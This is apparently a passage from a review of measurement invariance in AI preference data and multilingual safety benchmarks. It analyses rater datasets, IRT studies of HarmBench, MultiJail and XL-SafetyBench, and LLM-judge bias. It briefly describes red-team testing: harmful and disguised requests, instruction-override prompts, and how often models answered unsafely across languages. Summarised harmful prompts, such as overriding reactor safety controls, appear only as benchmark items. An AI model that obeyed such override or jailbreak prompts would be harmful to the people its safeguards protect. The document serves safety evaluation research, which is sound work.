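### Two readings of one word

Suppose a user asks how to prepare for surgery, and the developer asks raters which of two replies is more helpful. Reply A is brisk but 2 points ahead on thoroughness, while reply B leaves things out but is 1 point ahead on warmth.

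Raters in group 1 take "helpful" to mean thorough. For them r(A) − r(B) is 2, so they pick A 88 per cent of the time. Raters in group 2 take it to mean warm, which makes the difference −1, and they pick A 27 per cent of the time. If the developer hires equal numbers from each group, A wins 57 per cent of the choices and the reward model learns a gap of only 0.30 in its favour. That small gap suggests that raters barely distinguish between the replies, which is true of neither group. The result also depends on the mix of raters. If 70 per cent of them came from group 1, A would win 70 per cent of the choices.

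Now suppose that both groups understand "helpful" in the same way, as whatever serves the user best. Group 1 believes that complete information serves a patient best, and group 2 believes that reassurance does. The differences in reward are again 2 and −1, and every percentage stays the same. In both cases

r(A) − r(B) = 2 × weight on thoroughness − 1 × weight on warmth

With enough choices between varied replies, an analyst can estimate each group's weights. But no number of choices will show whether those weights reflect what the raters think "helpful" means or what they value. The developer needs to know which it is because a clearer question will not settle a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalization may be appropriate for such differences.

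Additional questions can separate the two explanations. The table shows how often group 2 would pick A under each, assuming that if only the reading differs, group 2 wants the same things from a reply as group 1:

| Question | Group 2 reads the word differently | Group 2 values different things |
|---|---|---|
| Which reply is more helpful? | 27% | 27% |
| Which reply is more thorough? | 88% | 88% |
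| Which reply would you rather receive? | 88% | 27% |

The question about thoroughness checks whether both groups see the replies alike. The question about receiving a reply doesn't use the word "helpful", so the answers differ only if the groups want different things. With several ratings of thoroughness and several of warmth for each reply, an analyst could also run the standard sequence of invariance tests. If the loading for "helpful" differed between the groups while the loadings for the other items did not, the groups would probably be interpreting the word differently.

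Raters' interpretations of "helpful" cannot always be separated from their values. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that "helpful" involves trade-offs, which people weigh according to their values. Someone may read the word as "warm" because they think people need warmth from help.

### Answers with no preference behind them

A rater may also have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers on several political issues correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Many seemed to have no stable opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

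Constructed preferences are judgements that people put together on the spot from whatever stands out. For example, people choose differently when a treatment is described as having a 90 per cent survival rate than when it is described as having a 10 per cent mortality rate, although the facts are the same. Ghafouri and colleagues see some value in these answers, because a rater who picks A in 75 per cent of contexts has a weak preference that a developer can reasonably train on.

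The remaining problem Ghafouri and colleagues describe is measurement non-invariance. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Asking the same question twice can expose a non-attitude, and rewording it can expose a constructed preference, but neither check detects non-invariance, because a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive will answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend factor analysis across groups, interviews, or tests for differential item functioning (DIF).

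Consistency checks can make non-invariance worse. In the example of the two replies, if each choice is independent, a rater from group 1 who judges the pair twice gives the same answer 79 per cent of the time. A rater from group 2 does so 61 per cent of the time, because the replies differ less in warmth than in thoroughness. A developer who keeps the most consistent raters would therefore drop more raters from group 2 than from group 1 and move the pool towards group 1's reading of helpfulness.

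### The consistency experiments

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent raters in two existing datasets. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 participants born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as 1 to 100. In *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

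In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone scored the same model's identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, relying on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

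They describe the scores as coming from different occasions, but some may be for replies shown together. After the opening turn, PRISM shows participants two replies from one model, sometimes identical, and several of the published examples are from the middle of a conversation. Kirk and colleagues had themselves compared the scores that the same person gave to duplicate replies, mostly ones shown together, and found a median difference of 1 point and a mean of 5.8.

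For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared prompts that make much the same request in different words. On three such pairs, 16.7 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, but 0 to a request to manipulate its boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. The average rating also fell from 79.6 for the first request to 64.7 for the second, so the wording affected raters generally. By contrast, two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs both averaged 6.2.

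In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave ratings averaging 13.2 points higher than the less consistent half. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half that amount, so the claim that filtering out inconsistent raters moved mean ratings by 13.2 points needs qualification. So does the claim that filtering flipped the majority harm label for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The paper's appendix describes a simulation with five raters per prompt. Drawing them only from the more consistent half changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11 per cent, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The 18.6 per cent figure may come from adding the two counts, which gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 per cent.

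This result's definition of consistency is also debatable. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared the variance of a person's ratings within a theme with the variance in random sets of their ratings. But Li and colleagues wrote their prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a careful rater should give different scores within a theme. Someone who gives 100 to everything involving children will seem very consistent. This could partly explain why the "consistent" raters were also the harsher ones (r = −0.65). Filtering on this measure may remove lenient people rather than careless ones.

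Neither experiment tests measurement invariance, because both compare raters with themselves rather than with equally severe raters from another group. The closest either comes to a group comparison is a model predicting inconsistency from age, education, politics and other traits, which explained almost none of it. This suggests groups are about equally consistent by this measure, but they could still consistently interpret the question differently from one another.

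### What each dataset could test

PRISM includes much of the data that the extra questions in the worked example would collect. After each conversation, participants rated the reply they had liked best in the opening turn on seven attributes, including whether it was well written, creative, safe and "helpful and relevant to my request". They then rated how much each attribute had mattered to their choice. An analyst could test whether the helpfulness item relates to the other six in the same way for British and American participants. The problem is that participants rated only their favourite replies, each from a different conversation.

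An opening survey avoids this problem, because everyone answered the same questions about how important each chatbot attribute is in general. Kirk and colleagues found that values, creativity and diversity of viewpoints clustered together, as did factuality, fluency and helpfulness. A configural test could check whether both clusters appear in each country. But these general answers correlated only weakly with the ratings people gave after conversations. The cluster that includes helpfulness also had average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100, which leaves little room for differences.

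Kirk and colleagues discuss measurement invariance directly and conclude that their data cannot distinguish people who give low scores out of habit from people whose communities the models serve badly. Standardizing each person's scores could therefore hide real dissatisfaction. The ranking of the 21 models was the same with raw and standardized scores, so the problem matters less for choosing the best model overall than for comparing how satisfied different groups are.

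The rankings varied by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Kirk and colleagues balanced the types of conversation, but participants wrote their own prompts, which may have differed between regions. Rankings based on only 100 people were very noisy, so some of these shifts may be due to chance.

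In PluriHarms, all 100 raters judged all 150 prompts, so an analyst can treat each prompt as an item and test it for differential item functioning (DIF) between, say, conservatives and liberals who are equally severe overall. With so few people in each group, this test would detect only large differences. Raters also saw an example for each end of the scale (a question about the weather in Seattle for 0 and one about trafficking children for 100), which should make the ends mean roughly the same to everyone. Li and colleagues found small interactions between raters' traits and prompt content. For example, the weight raters gave to harm to children varied slightly with their ethnicity, sexual orientation and politics. All raters lived in the United States and answered in English, so the dataset cannot be used to compare countries.

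*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons of replies by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same replies. Where those people come from different countries, an analyst can test whether a reply is more popular in one country than that country's general preferences predict.

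Participants picked the reply they preferred, so they did not need to share a definition of "helpful". But a single choice among four replies does not show how thorough or warm a person found each one. The best substitute for that information is the written reasons that accompany 44 per cent of the comparisons. One person, for instance, liked a reply for its measured advice and for recognizing that children develop at their own pace. An analyst could code these reasons to check whether people who chose differently saw different qualities in the replies, or saw the same qualities and wanted different ones.

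### The case for real differences in values

The survey of 15,000 people that preceded Community Alignment gives the strongest grounds for reading disagreement as a difference in values. It used replies written to differ in values, whereas the replies in most preference datasets differ in whatever ways the models happen to produce. For most prompts, one reply leaned towards secular or self-expression values, another towards traditional or survival values, and a third was balanced. *Cultivating Pluralism* gives the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. A chatbot might offer them the support of their faith or a secular message about healing, and someone who prefers the religious message has probably not misunderstood the question.

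People's preferences differed widely within every country. Translation cannot explain that spread, because most people in the same country read the same text in the same language. Differences in how harshly people rate cannot explain it either, because participants chose between responses rather than rating them.

Random choice could produce a similar spread, though. Participants saw 20 of 60 prompts, and about 14 concerned the two value dimensions, or roughly seven each if the designers divided them evenly. Each choice counted as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a person's score was the average. If everyone picked at random among the three written replies, the scores would centre on 0.5, but a quarter of people would score either above 0.65 or below 0.35. The survey's scores also centred near the balanced position. To rule out chance, an analyst would have to show that people's choices on half of the prompts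 predict their choices on the other half.

In PluriHarms, Li and colleagues gave language models 100 of a person's ratings and asked them to predict the other 50. GPT-5's predictions were off by 19.5 points on average, compared with 25.6 when it saw the average ratings of all participants instead. Purely random ratings would not be predictable in this way, but differences in severity would be, because a model can learn that someone usually gives scores 20 points above the average.

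In PRISM, two or more people scored the same reply to the same prompt in 40 cases, and their highest and lowest scores were 35.4 points apart on average. When a model answered "yes" to the question "Does God exist?", one person gave it 71 and two gave it 17. The average gap between people is far larger than the 5.8 points by which one person's scores for duplicate replies differed, although seeing duplicates together makes it easier to score them alike. Many of the 40 exchanges were greetings, where scores more likely differed because people used the slider differently than because they held different values.

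Together, these results make it hard to dismiss disagreement as noise. A difference in values is the natural explanation when people disagree over religious or secular comfort, but it is only one of several possible explanations when they differ in how they rate a greeting or judge helpfulness in general.

### A test that is still missing

No published study seems to have tested preference data from several countries for configural, metric and scalar invariance in sequence, though one may have been missed. The closest study is a survey of public opinion. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) measured support for military uses of AI in nine countries. Its model, with a single latent variable for support, passed the metric step, but CFI fell by .015 at the scalar step, more than the usual limit of .01. The paper therefore advises caution in comparing the countries' latent means.

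When the researchers separated lethal from non-lethal uses, CFI fell by only .009, just inside the limit. People in different countries may weigh the two differently when they think about military AI as a whole, much as raters may weigh thoroughness and warmth differently when they judge how helpful a reply is. If so, separate scores could be comparable even where the combined score is not.

The survey behind Community Alignment is probably the best existing material for testing measurement invariance in preferences. It has 42 prompts on the two value dimensions, professional translations, and an average of 3,000 people per country. The three written replies to each prompt form an ordered scale, such as traditional, balanced and secular, so an analyst could estimate loadings and thresholds for each prompt. A shifted threshold would mean that people in one country choose, for example, the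 religious reply to that prompt more often than their other choices predict. The analyst would have to review the translation and interview people to find the cause, as with any item that shows DIF.

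## Safety benchmarks in several languages

An AI model can answer thousands of prompts in any language, so a safety benchmark can have far more items than a survey of people. It also has far fewer respondents, since a study may include only a few dozen models, many of them closely related. Before comparing languages, evaluators need to know whether the benchmark measures one thing in English. If it doesn't, they have no single latent variable to look for when they run a configural test in the other languages.

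### What HarmBench measures

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five benchmarks into one safety score. Stewart and colleagues examined the four that might measure how readily a model refuses harmful requests. On three of them the average pass rate was above 90 per cent, which leaves too little variation between models to analyse. On the fourth, HarmBench, it was 67 per cent.

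To find out whether one latent variable could account for the HarmBench results, Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers, fitted several IRT models to the rest and checked how well each predicted the hidden ones. They measured this by log-loss, which is lower for better predictions. Log-loss can be converted into the probability that an IRT model typically gave to the answer that occurred:

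| Latent variables | IRT model | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Rasch | 0.330 | 72% |
| One | Two-parameter | 0.470 | 63% |
| One | Three-parameter | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three, by type of prompt | Two-parameter | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven, by subject | Two-parameter | 0.255 | 77% |

The three-parameter model gives even the weakest respondent a minimum chance of passing. With one latent variable, the two-parameter model did worse than the Rasch model, which is a special case of it, so the software probably estimated the two-parameter model badly. The fair comparison is therefore between 72 and 77 per cent. Separate latent variables for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text predict the answers clearly better than a single latent variable does.

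The copyright prompts account for much of the improvement. Readiness to refuse direct requests correlated at 0.79 with readiness to refuse embedded ones, but their correlations with copyright were only 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on what it memorized in training. When they removed the copyright prompts, two latent variables still predicted better than one, but only by about one percentage point. That comparison also used the two-parameter model that had done so badly on the full benchmark. The results strongly support scoring copyright separately but give much weaker support for separating direct from embedded requests.

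This mixture of latent variables could also explain most of the DIF between OpenAI and Anthropic models, which largely disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched the models within each type of prompt. When they matched by subject instead, the Mantel–Haenszel test flagged only two prompts, both about cybercrime. Comparisons between languages could be misleading for the same reason. If a model has memorized fewer protected texts in Swahili than in English, it may pass more copyright prompts in Swahili without being any readier to refuse, and those prompts would then seem to favour Swahili.

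### Three factors in eight benchmarks

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied 192 models and eight benchmarks containing 5,255 prompts. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained 47 per cent of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Three factors explained 77 per cent and had a CFI of 0.97.

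The first factor, called refusal strictness, has HarmBench and two similar benchmarks at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, at the other. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, so the two scores partly cancel out when averaged. If a score is based mostly on harmful requests, a developer can also raise it by training a model to refuse almost anything. Refusal strictness was unrelated to the second factor, truthfulness (a correlation of 0.01), but had a correlation of 0.65 with the third, contextual harm.

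The second and third factors are harder to interpret because each depends on only two benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer tests the refusal of harmful requests, yet it shares a factor with a test of truthfulness. AdvBench also tests refusal but shares one with a health benchmark. The factors also coincide with differences in scoring. Language models grade all four benchmarks in the first factor. The two in the second use a classifier and an automatic measure of text similarity, and the two in the third search the reply for set phrases. Some of the structure may come from these differences. But they would not easily explain why refusing harmful requests is opposed to answering harmless ones, since a shared scoring method should make two scores more alike.

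Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that they cannot cleanly decide between two factors and three, and that their factor names only summarize which benchmarks go together. Research by the institute Ai2 also supports the split between harmful and harmless requests. Using a related method called BenchMIRT, Ai2 found that the harmful prompts in the WildJailbreak benchmark were more closely associated with safety, and the harmless ones with general reasoning.

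With so few respondents, some of these estimates are fragile. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that AI benchmark data often depart from the conditions of human testing that standard IRT methods assume. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half. In the other half, those prompts kept only 28 per cent of their discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that discourage extreme values raised the figure to 68 per cent. An evaluator who finds that a prompt discriminates well in English and badly in Thai has to rule out this kind of noise before attributing the difference to language.

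### Separating a model's robustness from the language

The 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested on the harmful requests in MultiJail come from 16 closed models by five developers, most of them at four settings that control how random the replies are. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each of the ten languages, for about 1.9 million replies in all. A high unsafe-response rate in Swahili could mean that the model is less robust in Swahili, that the Swahili prompts are harder, or that a few prompts changed in translation. Their IRT model has a term for each:

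P(safe) = σ(a × [(θ + u) − (b + g + d)])

As before, θ is the model's robustness, b the prompt's difficulty and a its discrimination. The other terms depend on the language. The term u is the change in this model's robustness, g is the extra difficulty of every prompt in that language, and d is the extra difficulty of one particular prompt. Zhang and colleagues set u, g and d to zero in English, so θ is the model's robustness in English, although they describe it as independent of language.

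Suppose that a is 1, θ is 2 and b is 0, so that a model answers an English prompt safely 88 per cent of the time. In Swahili, u is −0.3, g is 0.2 and d is 0.5, which lowers the figure to 73 per cent. Every probability would stay the same if g were zero and every model's u were 0.2 lower. The Swahili test would then be harder only on particular prompts, rather than in general, and the models would be weaker in Swahili. Collecting more replies cannot show which set of values is correct, for the same reason that answers alone cannot show which anchor items are sound.

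Separating g, d and u requires assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assumed that most prompts barely shift, that a few shift a lot, and that 40 anchor prompts hardly shift at all. These assumptions separate g from d, but the division between g and u still depends on what the analyst considers plausible. Comparisons between models in the same language are safer. If one model loses 0.5 in Swahili and another gains 0.2, the difference between these changes is 0.7, and adding the same amount to both doesn't alter it.

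### One dominant factor, with the languages pooled

A single θ makes sense only if one latent variable explains most of the answers. In a factor analysis of the responses, Zhang and colleagues found that the first factor accounted for 7.37 times as much variance as the second, above the minimum ratio of 3 they had set. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

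This result seems to conflict with the HarmBench audit, but the benchmarks differ in content. None of MultiJail's 18 harm categories concerns copyright, which was the most distinct part of HarmBench. The MultiJail analysis also used a more lenient criterion, since a second factor can improve predictions even when the first is several times larger.

A dominant factor may not be the intended construct. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor in a large set of capability scores was largely a proxy for model size. In the MultiJail data, configurations of xAI's Grok responded unsafely up to 28 per cent of the time, while no other developer's configurations exceeded 12 per cent. Much of the dominant factor could therefore be the difference between Grok and the other models. This difference might well reflect readiness to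 refuse, but it comes from very few independent models.

Zhang and colleagues report a factor analysis of the pooled responses, not of each language separately. Establishing configural invariance would require showing that the same factor appears in each of the ten languages. For example, models that refuse one kind of harmful request in English might also tend to refuse the others, while in Javanese their answers might also depend on how well they understand the prompt. One strong factor in the pooled data could hide that difference.

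### Models that were least safe in English

Earlier research had found that models were less safe in languages with little training data. Zhang and colleagues found this for some models, but 22 of the 61 configurations had their highest unsafe-response rate in English. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Anthropic. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0 per cent of replies were unsafe in English and 12.3 per cent in Bengali.

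The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, so they are not independent respondents. Two settings of the same model differed in estimated robustness by only 0.04 on average, compared with 0.47 for different models with similar unsafe-response rates. When Zhang and colleagues kept one configuration of each model, six of the 16 were least safe in English, and the ranking of models hardly changed. The finding therefore holds up, but it rests on six models, most from one developer.

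A low rate of unsafe responses in Bengali might also mean that Grok did not understand the question. Zhang and colleagues had another model check for this, and it found signs of incomprehension in only about 2 per cent of Grok's replies in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. Removing those replies changed the rates by less than one percentage point. The check could miss cases where a model understood the request and tried to help but wrote an answer too vague to count as harmful. A manual review of 300 prompts and replies makes this less likely as a general explanation, since the English replies were detailed and compliant while those in the other languages were short refusals.

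Translation is another possible cause, because MultiJail's prompts were translated from English and some may have lost force. But a general loss of force should have made every model appear safer outside English, and GPT and Claude models were mostly less safe there. The contrast between developers is a comparison within each language, so it does not depend on how the analyst divides g from u.

On XSafety, 22 of 53 configurations were least safe in English, so the pattern is not specific to MultiJail. Which models show it depends on the benchmark, though. The XSafety group included eight more configurations from OpenAI and eight fewer from xAI than the MultiJail group.

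### Prompts that shift in translation

The median shift of a single prompt, d, was 0.46 in either direction. The formula multiplies d by the prompt's discrimination, which averaged 2.72, so a shift of 0.46 on a prompt with average discrimination can lower a model's chance of answering safely from 50 per cent to 22 per cent. The shifts are not just noise, because the estimates were stable when Zhang and colleagues split the data in half (r = 0.90), and including d made the IRT model better at predicting held-out answers. However, the exact sizes of the shifts depend on the anchors.

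Translation quality, as measured by automatic tools, explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in d, partly because very bad translations were rare. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found 40 of them poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed. The average shift was 0.58 for the poor or unintelligible translations and 0.13 for the good or excellent ones, so a bad translation can greatly affect the result for its own prompt without changing the overall correlation much.

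Among the prompts with the largest shifts, Zhang and colleagues identified six severe mistranslations, four in Bengali and two in Chinese. One Bengali translation turned a question about stealing a car into one about warming a car up. Models passed that version only 43 per cent of the time. Perhaps they answered the harmless question and the judge marked them down, or they guessed the original meaning. Either way, the pass rate does not measure how readily models refuse the English request.

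The car question also affects a broader conclusion. Zhang and colleagues report that large shifts cluster in physical crimes, such as theft and weapons offences, and suggest that models carry physical concepts across languages less reliably than abstract ones. Among the 100 largest shifts, those in the theft category average 4.0. But the car question accounts for at least eight of the 18 theft shifts, including the five largest in any category. Without those eight, the theft average is about 2.1, roughly the same as for discrimination. Fraud, which is not primarily a physical crime, has a slightly higher average than weapons.

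Some prompts shifted a lot despite an excellent translation. Native speakers examined 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some referred to things specific to one country, such as the American Social Security number. Others kept their literal meaning but seemed less threatening, or more formal or casual, in the new language. Such mismatches are a plausible cause of DIF, but the native speakers looked only at prompts with extreme shifts. Without the same review of prompts that barely shifted, we can't tell whether 12 in 30 is unusually high.

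English was the reference language throughout, so Zhang and colleagues refitted the model with each of the other nine languages as the reference. English remained the least safe language for 19 to 22 configurations. The lists of the 100 largest shifts changed more, and two lists typically shared about 55 entries. That is far more than chance would produce, but a team using such a list to choose prompts for retranslation would still get quite a different list if the reference changed. The refits also kept the 40 anchors that Zhang and colleagues had chosen by comparing each language with English, so the refits do not test that choice.

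### Discrimination and metric invariance

The IRT model of Zhang and colleagues gives each prompt the same discrimination in all ten languages, so it assumes metric invariance instead of testing it. Their checks cast doubt on this assumption. Logistic regression found non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine comparisons with English for anchor prompts, and 5.6 for the other prompts. By one measure, the median effect size was only slightly smaller for anchors than for the other prompts (0.056 against 0.063).

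Another reason for doubt is that models answer less consistently in low-resource languages, those with little training data. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a prompt ten times, models switched between safe and unsafe answers more often in these languages. This could mean more prompts happen to be near the models' threshold, but erratic answers also lower a prompt's discrimination.

Dhar and colleagues let discrimination vary by language, though they tested ability rather than safety. They gave about 100 open models 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and 400 general-knowledge questions in seven, then fitted a separate IRT model in each language (and, for general knowledge, in each subject area). Items that were hard in one language tended to be hard in others, with an average rank correlation of about 0.5 between languages. For discrimination, the average correlation was only 0.10.

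A low correlation does not by itself refute metric invariance. If all items had the same discrimination as one another in every language, the estimates would differ only by chance, and the correlation would be close to zero. Dhar and colleagues therefore split the models into two halves within each language of the mathematics test. The discriminations from the two halves correlated at 0.61, so the items do differ in how well they separate models, and the estimates of these differences are fairly reliable. Correcting for noise raises the correlation between languages to no more than about 0.17, so an item that separates strong models from weak ones in German may do so poorly in Thai.

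The difficulty of many items also shifted. Dhar and colleagues used the quarter of items with the most stable difficulty ranks as anchors and tested the rest against English. On average, 48.3 per cent of the tested mathematics items and 31.8 per cent of the tested general-knowledge items showed DIF. If the anchors are sound, those are roughly 36 and 24 per cent of all items. Swahili had the highest rate on general knowledge (69 per cent) and tied with Telugu for the highest on mathematics (63 per cent).

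These figures come from the Rasch model, which gives all items the same discrimination. If an item's curve is flatter in one language, the model may record part of that change as a change in difficulty. Dhar and colleagues did not test discrimination for DIF, because they could not identify anchor items whose discrimination stays the same across languages.

When metric invariance fails, pass rates can be misleading on the common question of whether safety training in English carries over to other languages. Suppose that training raises a model's robustness from 0 to 1 in both English and Swahili, and that the test prompts have a difficulty of 0 in both languages but a discrimination of 2 in English and 1 in Swahili. The model's pass rate then rises from 50 to 88 per cent in English, but only from 50 to 73 per cent in Swahili. A developer looking at pass rates would conclude that the training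 had carried over only partly, although robustness rose equally in both languages.

Differences between languages also affect attempts to shorten benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues selected three sets of 25 highly informative prompts that recover their three factors from less than 2 per cent of the full collection, but they caution that each new language would need its own calibration. Dhar and colleagues' results support this. When they chose general-knowledge items in one language by difficulty alone, the model rankings correlated at 0.88 with those from the full test in another language. When they also used discrimination, the correlation fell to 0.78.

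Safety prompts are probably no more stable across languages than ability-test questions, because a harmful request that depends on tone and local knowledge should be harder to translate faithfully than a mathematics problem. But ability tests are an imperfect guide to safety benchmarks, and Dhar and colleagues used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters.

### Prompts written for each country

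One response to faulty translation is to write new prompts for each country, as *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does for ten countries, using one language for each. The benchmark has 450 disguised harmful requests per country, half of them about harms specific to that country, such as fraud involving South Korea's system of rental deposits. It also has 100 everyday requests per country, each containing a detail that would offend local customs or break a local law, and a model passes if it identifies that detail. Language models wrote candidate items, and two native speakers per country chose the final ones.

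The ten leading models gave unsafe answers to 34.5 per cent of the American requests on average, compared with 57.0 per cent of those for the United Arab Emirates. The table includes four of the ten:

| Unsafe-response rate | United States | Spain | United Arab Emirates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.4% | 1.3% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1% | 48.2% | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 7.1% | 19.6% | 40.4% |
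| GPT-5.4 | 40.4% | 50.2% | 63.8% |
| Average of all ten | 34.5% | 48.3% | 57.0% |

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of country from that of language, because the benchmark pairs each country with a different language. They suggest comparing countries that share a language, such as Spain and Mexico. That would remove the difference in language, but the prompts would still differ. Because the countries have no prompts in common, there are no items that could serve as anchors. The Emirati prompts may be harder than another country's, and the two sets could be put on one scale only by assuming that the models are equally safe in both countries, which is what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

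Comparisons between models are again more informative. Grok was safer than Qwen on the American prompts and much less safe on the Spanish ones. A set of prompts that is harder for every model cannot reverse the order of two models, so Grok and Qwen must respond differently to something in the Spanish set, either the language or the subject matter. None of the ten models, including Grok, had its highest unsafe-response rate on the American prompts. The pattern that Zhang and colleagues found in earlier Grok models therefore does not seem to hold for all Grok models and all prompts.

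A pass-or-fail safety score counts an incoherent reply as safe, so for weak models it depends partly on language ability. Choi and colleagues also tested 27 models developed for particular countries, and counted irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals. Of the seven such models with unsafe-response rates below 35 per cent, four gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals. One of the apparently safest, the French model CroissantLLM, had an unsafe-response rate of 8.0 per cent but scored close to chance on a test of general knowledge. The score's dependence on language ability breaks the configural condition if the same models understand English well enough to give harmful help.

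On the everyday requests, the models detected the sensitive detail 69.5 per cent of the time for the United States but only 37.7 per cent for India. Choi and colleagues partly separated the effect of language from that of country by also giving the models the same scenarios in English. Switching to English raised the detection rate for countries with non-European languages and lowered it for those with European ones. Because the effect of language differs between countries, no single correction for it would make the scores comparable.

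### A joint government test

Government bodies have run into the same problems. The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Canada and elsewhere translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. Human annotators decided whether each reply was acceptable. The report does not identify which model got which results.

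On average, annotators accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's replies and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Other languages generally scored slightly below English and stayed within about 10 to 15 percentage points of it. The models were weakest at resisting attempts to override their instructions, where annotators accepted only about 50 per cent of replies in Japanese, Korean or Kiswahili for at least one model. On privacy, however, English scored 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the highest of several noisy scores is partly due to chance.

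Two respondents are too few to estimate a latent variable or test an item for DIF, so the exercise has to assume scalar invariance. The results also come from a single run in each language. Most languages had few annotators, and each institute covered only one to three languages, so a stricter team could make its languages seem less safe. The report attributes over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the replies, which suggests that annotator severity was not the main cause. But a real difference between two replies may come from the translation of the prompt.

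The Cantonese test shows that an accurate translation can still change what an item tests. The translators wrote for readers in Hong Kong, but the annotators judged the replies as they would apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt on intellectual property concerned a poem by T. S. Eliot, whose works left copyright in Canada in 2016. Helping with the request would not infringe copyright in Canada, though it might in a country where protection lasts 70 years after the author's death. The annotators concluded that the prompt no longer tested misuse. To keep testing respect for copyright, the translators would have had to replace the poem with one still protected in Canada, which would have made the Canadian item different from the original.

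## Automated judges as a source of group differences

Human annotators made the final judgments in the joint government exercise, but most safety benchmarks use another language model, known as an LLM judge, to grade responses. The judge is a second measuring instrument, so if a model's unsafe-response rate is higher in Thai than in English, the model may behave worse in Thai, or the judge may grade Thai replies more harshly.

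### Behaviour gap and judge gap

In any one language, the judge's error is the unsafe-response rate it reports minus the rate that correct grading would give. The difference between two languages then has two parts:

observed gap = behaviour gap + judge gap

The behaviour gap is the difference between the correct rates, and the judge gap is the difference between the judge's errors. Suppose a model answers 20 per cent of prompts unsafely in English and 24 per cent in Swahili. The judge never flags a safe answer, but it misses 5 per cent of the unsafe answers in English and 25 per cent in Swahili:

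| | English | Swahili | Swahili minus English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct unsafe-response rate | 20% | 24% | +4 points |
| Judge's error | −1 point | −6 points | −5 points |
| Reported unsafe-response rate | 19% | 18% | −1 point |

The model is less safe in Swahili, but the reported rates put English last.

False alarms raise the reported unsafe-response rate and matter most when unsafe answers are rare. If 2 per cent of answers are unsafe and the judge flags all of them plus 3 per cent of the safe ones, it reports a rate of about 5 per cent. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, checked 400 of GPT-4o's verdicts and found that the judge had missed 33 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 15 harmless ones. Together, these errors lower the reported rate in that sample by 4.5 percentage points. An evaluator would need these counts for each language to estimate a judge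 gap.

"Correct" also needs a standard. When a rubric depends on values, that standard is the judgement of the people the evaluator has chosen to follow.

### Verdicts that change with the language

A researcher can look for a judge gap by giving the judge the same content in several languages. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this with five judges, five datasets and 25 languages. The judges graded the datasets' own reference answers, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them in every language. Fu and Liu measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa:

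kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They report an average of about 0.3, where 1 is perfect consistency. The values in their main results table have lower averages, 0.24 for correct-or-incorrect verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5. Consistency was lowest in languages with little training data, and a judge trained specifically for multilingual use did no better than the others. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) found values between 0.20 and 0.55 for one judge on six datasets.

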